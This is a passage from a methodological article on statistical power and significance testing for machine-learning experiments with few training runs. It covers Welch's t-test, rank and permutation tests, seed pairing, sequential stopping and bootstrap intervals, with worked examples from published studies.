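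These simulations assume normal scores, but robustness scores can cluster, as they did for the hundred BERT networks tested on misleading sentence pairs. Colas and colleagues also simulated two-peaked distributions, giving one method twice the standard deviation of the other. For a gain of one standard deviation, the power of Welch's test at five runs fell from 0.269 to 0.188. At 20 runs it was 0.857, almost the same as before, so the shape of the distribution matters most at the small sample sizes people use.

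They then compared two real algorithms, Soft Actor-Critic (SAC) and Twin-Delayed DDPG (TD3), training each 192 times on the HalfCheetah robot. SAC's mean score was higher by 0.93 standard deviations, and with that many runs there is little doubt that the difference is real. They drew small samples from these runs to measure how often a study of ordinary size would have detected it.

The column headings in their table of results appear to be in the wrong order. It lists zero power for the t-test with two and three runs, which is what a rank test such as Mann-Whitney produces, because with so few runs no ordering of the scores is extreme enough to reach p < 0.05. In every other table in the paper the zeros are under the rank tests. With the headings corrected, Welch's test had the following power:

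| Runs per method | 3 | 5 | 7 | 10 | 15 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power to detect SAC's advantage over TD3 | 0.125 | 0.304 | 0.482 | 0.638 | 0.778 | 0.842 |

The paper recommends 10 to 15 runs to compare these algorithms' means and about five more to compare their medians. On the corrected reading, comparing the means takes between 15 and 20 runs, which is consistent with the 19 calculated from the formula. A study with five runs of each algorithm would have missed a large, real difference about 70 per cent of the time.

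The same approach works for any design that the formula doesn't fit. Card and colleagues describe the general method, which is to assume a process that generates the scores, draw many artificial data sets from it, run the planned test on each, and count how often the result is significant and in the right direction. This takes seconds for a test on training runs, and the assumed process can include clumps, skew or unequal spreads.

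In a worked power analysis in their 2018 tutorial, Colas and colleagues compared two variants of the algorithm DDPG that explore in different ways, starting with five runs of each. The mean scores were 3,523 and 4,905, with standard deviations of 1,341 and 990, and Welch's test gave p = 0.1. They calculated that the test had a 51 per cent chance of missing a true difference of the observed size, 1,382 points, with five runs of each variant, and a 19 per cent chance with ten. With ten runs of each, the observed difference was 1,633 points and p was 0.0037.

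The example is more optimistic than it looks, for two reasons. First, the power calculation is for a one-sided test, which can detect a difference in only one direction. For the usual two-sided test, the chance of missing a real difference would be about 68 per cent with five runs and 31 per cent with ten, and the formula gives 12 as the number of runs needed. Second, the effect size came from the first five runs, a practice that Card and colleagues warn about. This caused no problem here because the second gap was even larger than the first.

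### A robustness gain that five runs missed

Nugent and Deng (2026) faced this problem in a real robustness study, *Procedural Adversarial Learning*. They generate training images with a program whose settings control lighting, shapes and poses. During training, their method searches those settings for images on which the network performs poorly. They score each trained network by the largest error that a much stronger search can find. They then use the Mann-Whitney test to compare five runs of their method with five runs of each of four baselines on four tasks.

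Five runs per method were enough to detect a gain in 13 of the 16 comparisons. In those 13, every run of the new method had a lower worst-case error than every run of the baseline, which gives p = 0.0079, the smallest value the test can produce with five runs each. The other three comparisons were all on one task, estimating which way each point on a surface faces. The new method's worst-case error on that task averaged 27 degrees, against 43.4 for standard training with the same optimiser and 37.4 for the strongest baseline. These are big improvements, but the p-values were 0.056 and 0.15. Four of the new method's five runs had worst-case errors between 19.1 and 28.3 degrees, while the fifth reached 44.3.

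Nugent and Deng repeated the comparison with 15 runs. The gain hardly changed (the ratio to standard training went from 1.63 to 1.62), but every p-value was now 0.002 or lower. They estimate that the five-run comparison had a power of only 0.3. A reader who saw only the five-run result might have concluded that the method doesn't help on this task, when the study was too small to detect the gain reliably.

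Few groups follow up a non-significant result like this, and most couldn't afford the runs needed to detect smaller gains. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) applies the formula to language models trained further with reinforcement learning. The scores are for ordinary tasks such as mathematics and search, and their standard deviation between seeds is about 5 points. Detecting a 5-point gain then takes 16 runs per method, a 3-point gain 44 and a 2-point gain 99. Verma concludes that almost nobody's 2-point gains are defensible, including most of his own.

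Verma also points out that researchers partly control σ. In one of his comparisons, training with the network's weights stored at 4-bit precision cut the standard deviation to about a third. Since n depends on σ², the number of runs needed for the same claim fell from 56 to about seven. This reduction helps if the researcher wants to study the 4-bit version, but the result may not hold at full precision.

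He stresses that σ must be the standard deviation across runs. Neither the variation between checkpoints of a single run nor the error bar from having a limited number of test questions can justify a choice of how many seeds to use. Adding the test-set error bar to the spread across runs is also wrong when every run uses the same test set and the claim is about that test set. In an example from Knopov and Shvai, which tests whether two methods are practically equal, this mistake would have raised the number of runs required per method from five to 20.

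### What low power does to published gains

A study with too few runs can miss real robustness gains. Less obviously, having too few runs also affects the gains the study does detect, which is probably worse for readers.

With three runs per method, a gap must exceed about 2.3 observed standard deviations to be significant. If the true gain is one standard deviation, every significant result therefore overestimates the standardised effect by more than a factor of two. In the running example, where σ is 2.03 and the true gain is 2 points, the observed gap would typically have to exceed 4.6 points to be significant.

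Measured in points, the exaggeration is slightly smaller, because the three runs of each method sometimes lie close together, which lowers the threshold for significance. For an ordinary t-test on normally distributed scores, significant gaps average 1.9 times the true gain with three runs per method, 1.7 times with five, 1.3 times with ten and 1.1 times with twenty. If the true gain is only half a standard deviation, significant gaps from three runs average more than three times the true gain, and about one in eleven of those gaps favours the worse method.

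When a result from three runs is significant, the reported gain tends to be too large. The "±" beside it also tends to be too small, because samples with an unusually low spread pass the test more easily. Anyone who plans a replication from those two numbers will train far too few networks and may then report that the gain has disappeared.

Card and colleagues describe the same effect for test set size. In their example, a new language model is truly 2 points more accurate than the old one, the two models agree on 90 per cent of examples, and the test set has 500 examples. Power is about 0.25, and statistically significant differences average 1.9 times the true difference, or nearly 4 points. With 2,000 examples, power rises to nearly 0.80 and the ratio falls to 1.1. They did not analyse variation between training runs, because papers reported too little about it.

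Low power also changes how many significant findings are true. *Bad Smells in Software Analytics Papers* (2018) gives the standard formula. If R is the odds, before the experiment, that a tested effect is real, then the share of significant results that reflect a real effect is

power × R / (power × R + α).

Suppose researchers test 100 new training methods, of which 20 are better than the baseline by one standard deviation and 80 make no difference. A test with a 5 per cent false positive rate will flag about four of the 80, however many runs there are. The number of runs affects only how many of the 20 better methods the test finds.

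| Runs per method | Good methods found, of 20 | False alarms, of 80 | Share of significant results that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.3 | 4 | 37% |
| 5 | 5.4 | 4 | 57% |
| 10 | 11.1 | 4 | 73% |
| 20 | 17.2 | 4 | 81% |

The proportion of good methods is made up, and the real one is unknown. The table also slightly overstates the problem of false alarms, because in half of them the baseline would come out ahead, and nobody would report those as robustness gains. Leaving them out raises the share for three runs to 53 per cent. But the calculation assumes one test per method, and researchers who try several versions and report the best will get more false alarms.

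The table suggests that, for a given p-value threshold, a significant result from three runs is weaker evidence of a real gain than one from twenty, and gives a less accurate estimate of the gain's size. Reaching significance despite the noise in a small study therefore doesn't make a result more convincing.

### Estimating the spread from a pilot

The formula requires σ, which is unknown before the experiment. Researchers usually estimate it with a pilot, training each method a few times and using the standard deviation of the results to plan the main experiment. But an estimate from three to five runs is very uncertain.

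Treating the five runs of each method in the invented table as a pilot gives an estimate of 2.03 for σ, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 1.4 to 3.9, assuming normal scores and equal spreads. Because n depends on σ², detecting a 2-point gain could take anywhere from 8 to 60 runs, so the formula's answer of 17 is little more than a guess at the order of magnitude.

Small samples also underestimate the standard deviation more often than they overestimate it, which can lead researchers to plan too few runs. In their 2018 tutorial, Colas and colleagues show that an estimate from five runs can easily be 40 per cent too low. In their example, a researcher with such an estimate would choose seven runs per method when the experiment needed 17.

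Knopov and Shvai tested sample sizes calculated from small pilots, using a public collection of 1,000 small networks, all trained on CIFAR-10 by the same method with different seeds. They repeatedly drew a pilot of five runs per method, calculated how many runs an experiment would need for 80 per cent power, and drew that many fresh runs for the final test. Because they were testing whether two methods are practically equal, their formula is slightly different, but it depends on σ² in the same way. Two-thirds of the pilots led to an experiment that was too small. The experiments achieved a power of 0.66 with one equivalence margin and 0.60 with a stricter one.

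Part of the shortfall came from rare bad seeds. A minority of the 1,000 networks had trained poorly, and about 60 per cent of ten-run pilots included none of the worst 5 per cent. Robustness scores can have the same problem. In Nugent and Deng's replication, two of the 15 runs had a worst-case error above 40 degrees. If that is the true rate, about half of all five-run pilots would include no such run and would make the method look far more stable than it is.

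Their study also shows why a pilot should include both methods. The strongest baseline had a standard deviation of 1.5 degrees across five runs, while the new method's was 11 degrees. A researcher who had piloted only the baseline would have calculated that a single run was more than enough to detect the 10-degree gap between them. Averaging the two variances gives nine runs per method.

A simple remedy from medical statistics is to plan with a deliberately high estimate of σ². Whitehead and colleagues describe a method that the statistician Browne proposed in 1995. If s² is the pooled variance from the pilot, with k degrees of freedom (2m − 2 for m runs of each method), the one-sided upper confidence limit is

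s² × k / χ²₁₋ₓ,ₖ,

where X is the confidence level and the denominator is the value that a chi-squared variable with k degrees of freedom stays below with probability 1 − X. Browne recommended X = 80 per cent. If the scores are normal, the main experiment then has at least the intended power in about 80 per cent of cases. Choosing 50 per cent instead corrects for the tendency to underestimate, but, as *Sample size requirements to estimate key design parameters* notes, the experiment then reaches the intended power only half the time.

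With five pilot runs per method, k is 8, and using the 80 per cent limit multiplies both the variance and the required number of runs by 1.74. The table shows the effect on the running example, assuming that pilots of different sizes all gave the same estimate of 2.03.

| Pilot runs per method | Multiplier | Runs per method to detect 2 points |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.43 | 40 |
| 5 | 1.74 | 29 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 23 |
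| 20 | 1.24 | 21 |

When Knopov and Shvai used this limit on their 1,000 networks, power rose from 0.66 to 0.80 for the first margin and from 0.60 to 0.78 for the stricter one. The average number of runs, including the pilot, rose from 34 to 50 for the first margin and from 77 to 121 for the stricter one. The method doesn't fully solve the problem of rare bad seeds, because the limit was above the true variance in only 61 per cent of pilots, when it should have been above it in 80 per cent.

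A larger pilot needs a smaller safety margin, but each pilot run takes as much compute as any other run. Colas and colleagues recommend at least 20 pilot runs, and *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) suggests about ten. Whitehead and colleagues looked for the pilot size that minimises the combined size of the pilot and the main trial, using a different correction from Browne's. For trials with 90 per cent power, they recommend 10 patients per group if the standardised effect is about 0.8, 15 if it is about 0.5, and 25 if it is 0.2. Ten runs per method therefore seems a sensible pilot for anyone hoping to detect a gain of about one standard deviation, though that is as large as the main experiment in most papers.

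It is safest to leave the pilot runs out of the final test, as Knopov and Shvai advise. Including them makes the number of runs depend on scores that the test analyses, so the usual false positive rate may no longer apply.

A group that can do only a fixed number of runs can instead calculate how large a gain it could detect. An ordinary t-test has 80 per cent power to detect a gain of about 3.1 standard deviations with three runs per method, 2.0 with five and 1.3 with ten. At the running example's spread, those are gains of 6.3, 4.1 and 2.7 points. A team that expects a 2-point improvement and can run each method only five times would know before training that the comparison will probably be inconclusive, and could look for a less noisy benchmark.

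## Can Welch's t-test be trusted with three to ten runs?

With three to ten runs, Welch's t-test is the safest of the common tests, but only if the two methods' scores have distributions of roughly the same shape. When one method's scores are skewed, the false positive rate can rise from 5 to about 10 per cent, and when a method occasionally produces a very bad run, it can rise much further. Researchers can raise it just as much by pooling related runs or by adding runs until the result is significant.

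### The calculation

For two methods with n₁ and n₂ runs, mean scores x̄₁ and x̄₂, and standard deviations s₁ and s₂, Welch's statistic is

t = (x̄₂ − x̄₁) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂).

The denominator is the standard error of the difference, estimated from the runs themselves. How far this raises the threshold above 1.96 depends on the degrees of freedom, ν, given approximately by the Welch–Satterthwaite formula:

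ν = (s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)² / [(s₁²/n₁)²/(n₁ − 1) + (s₂²/n₂)²/(n₂ − 1)].

With five runs per method, the test has ν = 8 degrees of freedom if the two standard deviations are equal. ν falls towards 4 if one method accounts for nearly all the variance, because the standard error is then estimated almost entirely from that method's five runs.

In the invented table, s₁²/n₁ is 3.025/5 = 0.605 and s₂²/n₂ is 5.25/5 = 1.05. The standard error is √1.655 = 1.29, so t is 1.55 with about 7.5 degrees of freedom, and p ≈ 0.16. The threshold for t at 7.5 degrees of freedom is 2.33, so the 95 per cent confidence interval is 2.0 ± 3.0, or −1.0 to 5.0 points. The ten runs are compatible with the new method being anywhere from slightly worse than the baseline to much better.

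The ordinary t-test, which assumes equal variances, gives the same t and almost the same p-value here. The two tests can disagree sharply when the numbers of runs differ. Suppose a baseline has 20 runs with a standard deviation of 1 point, and a new method has three runs with a standard deviation of 3. The standard error of the difference in means is about 1.7 points, but the ordinary test estimates it at about 0.8 because its variance estimate depends mostly on the 20 baseline runs. Welch's test is therefore the better choice for anyone who reuses a large set of baseline runs.

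### How often it gives false alarms

In their 2019 guide, Colas and colleagues also ran their simulations with no true difference between the methods, so every significant result was a false alarm. They used normal, two-peaked and log-normal distributions, the last of which have a long tail on one side. They aligned the means of the distributions, except for the Mann-Whitney test, where they aligned the medians.

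| Distributions compared | Welch's test | Mann-Whitney test |
|---|---|---|
| Two normal | about 0.05 | about 0.05 or less |
| Two with two peaks, one twice as spread out | slightly above 0.05 below 10 runs | above 0.1 at every sample size |
| Two log-normal, one twice as spread out | about 0.07, even with 50 runs | 0.05 or less above 10 runs |
| Normal and log-normal, equally spread out | above 0.05, up to about 0.1 | very high, and rising with more runs |
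| Normal and log-normal, the latter twice as spread out | about 0.1, even with many runs | very high |

Welch's test always had a slightly lower false positive rate than the ordinary t-test, and its power was about the same. Results were also close to normal when Colas and colleagues used real scores from the algorithms SAC and TD3, shifted to have equal means. In their 2018 tutorial, however, they repeatedly split 42 runs of a single algorithm into two groups, and Welch's test gave a significant difference somewhat more than 5 per cent of the time when the groups were small. The 42 scores seemed to form two clusters.

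Skewness causes false alarms because a small sample usually misses the long tail. The sample mean is then too close to the bulk of the scores and the sample standard deviation is too small, and both errors inflate t. If both methods are skewed in the same way, the errors in their means tend to cancel in the difference. Welch's test therefore performs worst when only one method has the long tail.

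Colas and colleagues recommend a stricter significance threshold, such as 0.01, when the shape of the distribution is uncertain. In the running example, this would raise the smallest significant gap from 3.0 to 4.4 points, but the method is expected to gain only 2.

### Which shapes robustness scores take

Scores near 0 or 100 per cent are usually skewed because they can vary in only one direction. If a baseline scores near 0, as BERT did on the misleading passive sentences, and a new method scores well above that, only the baseline's scores are skewed, which is the unfavourable case for Welch's test. But the gain is then often so large that the choice of test hardly matters.

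Long tails also appear far from the limits. The 1,000 small CIFAR-10 networks that Knopov and Shvai analysed had a mean accuracy of 49 per cent, but the worst tenth were at least 2 points below the median and the worst network was 8 points below. When they drew both groups from this collection and shifted one by a known amount, tests based on Welch's statistic wrongly ruled out that shift at most 5.5 per cent of the time, because both groups had the same tail and its effects cancelled.

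Two clusters of runs are a more serious problem if one cluster is rare. Suppose a baseline always scores within a few tenths of a point of 61 per cent. The new method scores about 63 in nine runs out of ten, but in the tenth its training fails and it scores 43. Both methods have a mean of 61. If the new method's sample contains no failed run, Welch's test reports a highly significant 2-point gain. The false positive rate is therefore about 59 per cent with five runs of each method, 35 per cent with ten and 12 per cent with twenty. Lowering the threshold to 0.01 barely helps, because the p-values of these false positives are very small.

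Colas and colleagues would not have seen anything this bad, because their two-peaked distribution put half the runs in each cluster. Knopov and Shvai warn that in their own setting, rare failures can make two methods look equivalent when none appear in the sample. They advise inspecting every run's score and estimating the failure rate separately, but admit that a short series without failures can't rule them out. No test can correct for failures that never appeared in the data. If a paper prints all its scores, readers can at least see that one run in five collapsed, which a mean and a "±" would hide.

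### Rank and permutation tests

When scores are skewed, researchers often switch to a test that doesn't assume normality. The Mann-Whitney test compares every run of one method with every run of the other and counts how often the new method wins. In the running example, the new method wins 19 of the 25 comparisons, and the exact p-value is 0.22.

A permutation test uses the actual scores. It goes through all 252 ways of labelling five of the ten runs "new" and the rest "baseline", and counts those that produce a gap at least as large as the observed one in either direction. For the invented scores the count is 40, so p = 40/252 = 0.16, practically the same as Welch's result.

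Both tests have a minimum possible p-value. The observed labelling and its mirror image always count towards it, so with three runs per method, which allow 20 labellings, p can't be lower than 2/20 = 0.10. The minimum is 0.029 with four runs and 0.008 with five. Suppose three baseline runs score 60.0, 60.1 and 60.2, and three runs of a new method score 70.0, 70.1 and 70.2. An exact permutation test still gives 0.10, while Welch's p-value is below one in a million. The difference comes entirely from the assumption of normality, which can't be checked with three runs. There is little reason to doubt the gain here, but Welch's p-value shouldn't be taken literally.

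Colas and colleagues advise against permutation tests below ten runs because of their high false positive rates, but those rates seem to come from an error in their program. With two runs per method, their version detects a gain of half a standard deviation 30 per cent of the time, while an exact test can never reach significance because its smallest possible p-value is 0.33. The figures are consistent with a program that counts permuted gaps equal to the observed gap as smaller. An exact test keeps its false positive rate at or below the chosen significance level, but it has too little power with so few runs.

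However, a permutation test is exact only under the null hypothesis that the two methods have identical distributions, as Mathieu, Della Vecchia and colleagues (2023) explain in *AdaStop*. If the distributions have equal means but different shapes, the test holds its error rate only approximately, and only with enough runs.

This problem is worse for rank tests, and adding runs doesn't fix it. In the example with rare failures, the new method wins 90 per cent of pairings although the means are equal. Each failure lowers the score by 20 points, but a rank test counts it only as a low rank. With 50 runs per method, Mann-Whitney would find a significant difference almost every time, compared with about 12 per cent of the time for Welch's test. That result would correctly show that the new method usually wins, but it wouldn't be evidence of a higher mean. When Colas and colleagues compared normal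 with log-normal scores, the false positive rate likewise kept rising as runs were added, because more scores from the long tail landed at the top of the ranking.

### Pairing runs by seed

Many researchers train both methods with seeds 0, 1 and 2 and then apply a paired t-test, which analyses the difference within each seed. If the methods have standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂, and their scores on the same seed have correlation ρ, the variance of the mean difference over n pairs is

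(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂)/n.

A positive correlation between paired scores reduces the variance of the difference in means, and with equal spreads a correlation of 0.5 halves it. But the paired test has only n − 1 degrees of freedom, so its threshold is higher, at 4.30 instead of 2.78 with three runs per method. For normal scores with equal spreads, the paired confidence interval is narrower on average than the unpaired one only if the correlation exceeds about 0.5 with three pairs, 0.3 with five and 0.1 with ten.

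Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, found a case where pairing helps a great deal. The study trained tax policies in a simulated economy, with and without a universal basic income, using 22 shared seeds. Correlations between same-seed outcomes ranged from 0.68 to 0.99. In one comparison, the basic income changed a measure of wealth inequality by −0.039, with a 95 per cent interval of −0.052 to −0.027 when the runs were paired and −0.097 to 0.018 when they were not. Sharma suggests that each seed tends to lead the simulation into one of a few economic regimes, and that adding the basic income seldom changes which one.

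We have less reason to expect this of image classifiers. A seed only sets where a stream of random numbers starts. If a new method draws one extra number per image, for instance to choose an augmentation, the two methods end up using different numbers for the same steps, and their runs have little in common despite sharing a seed. Jordan found that even otherwise identical runs diverge after a slight change to a single weight. Different architectures can't share initial weights, but they can share other things. In *Memory or a Clock?* (2026), which compares networks with and without memory over 30 shared seeds, the seed also fixes the order in which both visit the training maps.

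Knopov and Shvai checked four networks from an earlier study, which had used two training methods with seeds 42 and 123. The networks' scores for individual images had a correlation of 0.878 between methods when the seed was the same and 0.876 when it was different. Both figures are high because some images are hard for every network, but sharing a seed added almost nothing. A paired test relies on the correlation between runs' overall scores, which correlations between image scores don't directly give and two seeds are too few to estimate.

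Two comparisons of small CIFAR-10 networks, each with ten matched seeds, provided better data on whole runs. The correlations between matched runs were −0.23 and −0.44, neither distinguishable from zero. If these estimates were accurate, a paired experiment would need 36 runs in total for the first comparison and 28 for the second, whereas an unpaired one would need 28 and 20. The correlation was 0.48 on one task for networks fine-tuned from 25 shared pre-trained BERT models, where each pair had a substantial common starting point.

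It therefore makes sense to pair runs that share a pre-trained checkpoint, a training subset or a data split, and to use separate seeds otherwise. Researchers should choose between the two designs before seeing the scores, since picking whichever analysis gives the smaller p-value raises the false positive rate. Exact tests are also weak for small numbers of pairs. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) describes an exact test that tries every combination of signs for the within-seed differences. It assumes that the differences are symmetric around zero when there is no effect, and with five pairs its smallest two-sided p-value is 2/32, or about 0.06.

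### Twelve pairs or four?

*Attention Drift Regularization with Adaptive Initialization for Domain-Robust Visual Recognition* (Rai and Kurmi, 2026) shows how much the choice of unit can matter. Rai and Kurmi add a term to the training loss that discourages a network's features from depending on exactly where it directs its attention. They test networks on kinds of image absent from training, using the PACS and VLCS collections. For the significance test, they train networks on three seeds with each of four existing objectives, including ERM, both with and without the term. This gives 12 matched differences per collection.

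The average gain was 1.38 points on PACS and 1.66 on VLCS. A paired t-test on the 12 differences gave p = 0.00092 for PACS and p = 0.00017 for VLCS, and Rai and Kurmi conclude that the gains reflect a systematic effect rather than seed variation.

The test treats the 12 differences as independent draws from one population, but they cluster by objective. On VLCS, the three gains for ERM were 2.81, 3.77 and 2.81 points, while none of the other nine exceeded 1.83. Running three seeds of one objective helps estimate the gain for that objective, but provides much less information about how the term would work with a fifth objective. Averaging the seeds first leaves four differences, one per objective. A t-test on those gives the same average gains but much weaker evidence, with p = 0.031 for PACS and p = 0.046 for VLCS.

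The right analysis depends on the claim. If the claim concerns only the average over these four objectives, the seeds are the units. *Probe with Participation Trophies* takes this approach, averaging related scores within each seed before comparing. Applied to Rai and Kurmi's results, it leaves three differences per collection and gives p = 0.024 and p = 0.002. If the claim is that the term helps training objectives in general, as the paper's discussion suggests, the objectives are the units, and four hand-picked ones are a small sample. The gains are probably real on either reading, but the p-value of 0.00092 for PACS is too small by a factor of about 30.

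Without pooling, Welch's test compares three runs with the term against three without it. For ERM on PACS, the scores were 79.12 ± 1.49 without the term and 81.47 ± 1.08 with it, which gives t = 2.2 and p = 0.10. On VLCS, where the runs varied much less, a gain of 3.13 points gives p ≈ 0.001. When the four objectives are tested separately, none reaches p < 0.05 on PACS and two do on VLCS.

Pairing the three ERM runs on PACS by seed would reduce p from 0.10 to 0.018, because the correlation between same-seed scores is 0.96. But with three pairs, a correlation at least that strong appears about one time in five when the true correlation is zero, so the scores alone can't justify pairing.

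Some researchers don't pool results across seeds. *Phantom Gains* (2026) reports that one way of training a language model on its own answers raised accuracy by 4.0 points with one seed and lowered it by 2.8 and 1.0 points with two others. It gives this spread without a pooled p-value, on the grounds that three seeds can't support one.

### Adding runs until the result is significant

A researcher who gets p = 0.16 after five runs per method may decide to train a few more. Testing again after each batch and stopping as soon as p falls below 0.05 raises the false positive rate above 5 per cent, because each test is another chance for noise to push p below the threshold. Researchers rarely add runs once a result is significant, so false positives are seldom corrected in the same way.

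*Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* (Pocock, 1978) calculates the effect for medical trials whose results are analysed after each equal-sized batch of patients. The same calculation applies to batches of runs, though it assumes a known variance and is only approximate for very small batches.

| Number of tests | Chance of at least one false positive | Threshold per test that keeps this chance at 5% |
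|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.05 |
| 2 | 8% | 0.029 |
| 3 | 11% | 0.022 |
| 5 | 14% | 0.016 |
| 10 | 19% | 0.011 |
| 20 | 25% | 0.0075 |

A researcher who tests after 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25 runs per method has about a 14 per cent chance of a false positive. If the researcher keeps adding runs and retesting indefinitely, the chance approaches 100 per cent.

Selecting runs after seeing their results is even worse. *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning (Extended Version)* (2025) describes a simulation in which a researcher picks the seeds that favour a method with no real advantage. The method came out significantly better in a paired t-test 141 to 191 times, depending on the setting, whereas randomly chosen seeds would have produced about 50 false positives.

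The simplest protection is to fix the number of runs in advance and test once. A researcher who wants the option of stopping early can instead plan repeated tests in advance. Pocock's method uses the same stricter threshold for every test, as in the last column of the table. O'Brien and Fleming's method, which *Group sequential analysis of marked point processes* summarises, requires much stronger evidence at early tests, leaving the final threshold closer to 0.05. In a simulation of website experiments with 500 people per group, *Approaches to analyzing binary data for large-scale A/B testing* found that one planned early test raised the maximum group size by less than 4 per cent.

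*Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) notes that any set of thresholds that adds up to 0.05 is also valid, as long as the researcher fixes them in advance and each test is valid by itself. This rule does not assume equal batches.

Mathieu and colleagues designed AdaStop specifically for training runs. It applies a permutation test after each batch and divides the 5 per cent significance level equally among the planned tests. With six batches of five runs per method, the first threshold is 0.0083, just above the smallest p-value that five runs per method can produce, so the experiment stops after the first batch only if every run of one method beats every run of the other. In their demonstration with a maximum of 30 runs per method, the test distinguished SAC from another algorithm, PPO, after five runs each on the simulated robot HalfCheetah, but 30 runs each were not enough on another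 simulated robot, Hopper. They describe the two algorithms as performing equally on Hopper, but a non-significant result cannot establish that.

Other methods let a researcher stop at any time without planning the number of tests. One uses e-values, measures of evidence that average at most 1 when the null hypothesis is true. *Optimizing Social Utility in Sequential Experiments* (2026) explains that a researcher can accumulate them as data arrive and reject the null hypothesis once the total reaches 20, with at most a 5 per cent chance of ever doing so wrongly. Repeated testing can still cause false alarms with Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data, although they are sometimes said to be immune to it. *Precision and Decisiveness as Goals* (2026) cites simulations of coin flips in which stopping on a Bayes factor led to false alarms in just over 20 per cent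 of cases.

An experiment can still be valid after an unplanned look at the results. Nugent and Deng added runs after a non-significant result, but their second set of p-values was far below 0.025, the threshold for each test when the 5 per cent is split between two. If the second p-value is 0.04, above that threshold, the cleanest remedy is to choose a number of new runs, train them all and test only those.

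## When do bootstrap intervals work?

Bootstrap intervals work when a researcher has at least about 20 runs per method, or when the score is an average over many tasks with a separately trained network for each. With three to ten runs on a single benchmark, the intervals are too narrow. At five runs per method, the false positive rate is about 12 per cent instead of 5. Many people choose the bootstrap for small samples, where it works worst, because it doesn't assume normally distributed scores.

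### Resampling the runs

The bootstrap treats the observed runs as a stand-in for all the runs one might have trained. In their 2018 tutorial, Colas and colleagues describe the usual version, the percentile bootstrap. For the invented table it works like this:

1. Draw five scores at random from the baseline's five, putting each one back after drawing it, so that some scores can appear twice and others not at all. Do the same for the new method.
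2. Subtract the mean of the baseline's draw from the mean of the new method's draw.
3. Repeat this thousands of times.
4. Sort the differences and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles as the ends of the 95 per cent interval.

One draw might give 62.4, 60.1, 60.1, 63.0 and 58.7 for the baseline and 66.2, 61.5, 62.9, 62.9 and 66.2 for the new method, a difference of 3.1 points. Over many draws, the differences roughly follow a normal distribution with a mean of 2.0 and a standard deviation of 1.15. The bootstrap interval is about 2.0 ± 1.96 × 1.15, or −0.3 to 4.3 points, while Welch's interval is −1.0 to 5.0. Both include zero, though the bootstrap interval barely does.

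### Why the interval is too narrow

The bootstrap interval is only three-quarters as wide as Welch's, for two reasons. One is that the bootstrap treats the five observed scores as the whole population. Scores lie closer to their own mean than to the true mean, which is why the usual sample variance s² divides by n − 1. The bootstrap in effect divides by n, so its variance for the mean of n runs is

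((n − 1)/n) × s²/n.

*What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap* (2014) explains that this makes the standard error too small by a factor of √((n − 1)/n), or 11 per cent with five runs.

The other reason, which has a larger effect here, is that the percentile bootstrap doesn't allow for the uncertainty in s. Welch's test does so by using a threshold of 2.33 standard errors for these ten runs. The bootstrap in effect uses 1.96, which makes the interval another 16 per cent narrower. Drawing more resamples doesn't help with either problem, because it only reduces the random error in calculating the interval, which would still be too narrow.

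The table shows the combined effect for normally distributed scores with equal spreads. The values come from the same normal approximation, except for the false positive rate at two runs, which is exact.

| Runs per method | Width compared with Welch's interval | False positive rate, intended 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32% | 33% |
| 3 | 58% | 18% |
| 5 | 76% | 12% |
| 10 | 89% | 8% |
| 20 | 94% | 6% |
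| 50 | 98% | 5.5% |

Knopov and Shvai explain the result for two runs per method. The interval then stretches from the smallest to the largest difference between a run of one method and a run of the other, so it excludes zero whenever both runs of one method beat both runs of the other. If the methods are equally good, the four runs can rank in six orders, counting only which method each run belongs to, and in two of those orders one method takes the top two places. A nominal 95 per cent interval therefore covers the true difference of zero only two-thirds of the time.

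### False alarms in practice

In their 2019 guide, Colas and colleagues found that the bootstrap had very high false positive rates unless each method had more than 40 runs, and they advise against using it with fewer than 50. In their 2018 tutorial, random splits of 42 runs gave a false positive rate of around 10 per cent with five runs per group, and they set the minimum at 20. The minimum of 20 seems reasonable for scores that are close to normal, since the calculated false positive rate at 20 runs is only slightly above 5 per cent.

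The bootstrap can look more powerful than Welch's test because its higher false positive rate also leads it to detect more real differences. In the 2019 simulations with normal scores and five runs per method, it detected a gain of one standard deviation 46 per cent of the time, against 27 per cent for Welch's test.

In the 2018 tutorial, Colas and colleagues compared DDPG with itself, and both the bootstrap and Welch's test wrongly found a difference. The bootstrap interval was 259 to 1,564 points of reward. When they compared the two variants of DDPG with five runs each, Welch's test found no significant difference, but the bootstrap interval excluded zero. The paper prints that interval as 795 to 2,692, but the lower end looks like a misprint because the standard deviations imply a value near 75, which would put zero only just outside the interval. Ten runs of each variant later confirmed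 the difference, but this doesn't show that the bootstrap is reliable, since it also found a difference between DDPG and itself.

Some researchers use the bootstrap on a few runs without treating it as a test. *Synthetic and Derived Training Images for Campus Waste Detection* (2026) compares ways of training an object detector, with four matched seeds per setting. Four differences can be resampled in only 4⁴ = 256 ways, so the paper lists them all. It describes an interval that excludes zero as agreement among these four runs, not as statistical significance. This caution is justified because, if two settings are equally good, all four differences will have the same sign one time in eight, and the interval will then exclude zero.

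*Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) instead recommends the bootstrap as the default for most comparisons, and intervals based on the t distribution when the scores meet their assumptions. In its example, which has 30 runs, the two kinds of interval would be nearly the same width. This advice is hard to follow with five runs, because five scores are too few to check the shape of their distribution.

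The bootstrap also assumes that the sample resembles the population. If a training method's rare failed runs are missing from the sample, they are missing from every resample too, so the bootstrap gives the same false confidence as Welch's test, and its interval is narrower.

### Many tasks at once

*Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) makes the best-known case for the bootstrap. It recommends the method for as few as three to ten runs when the score summarises many tasks, which is why it only seems to contradict Colas and colleagues. Its main example is Atari 100k, a benchmark of 26 video games on which researchers train a new network for each run of each game, so five runs per game means 130 networks.

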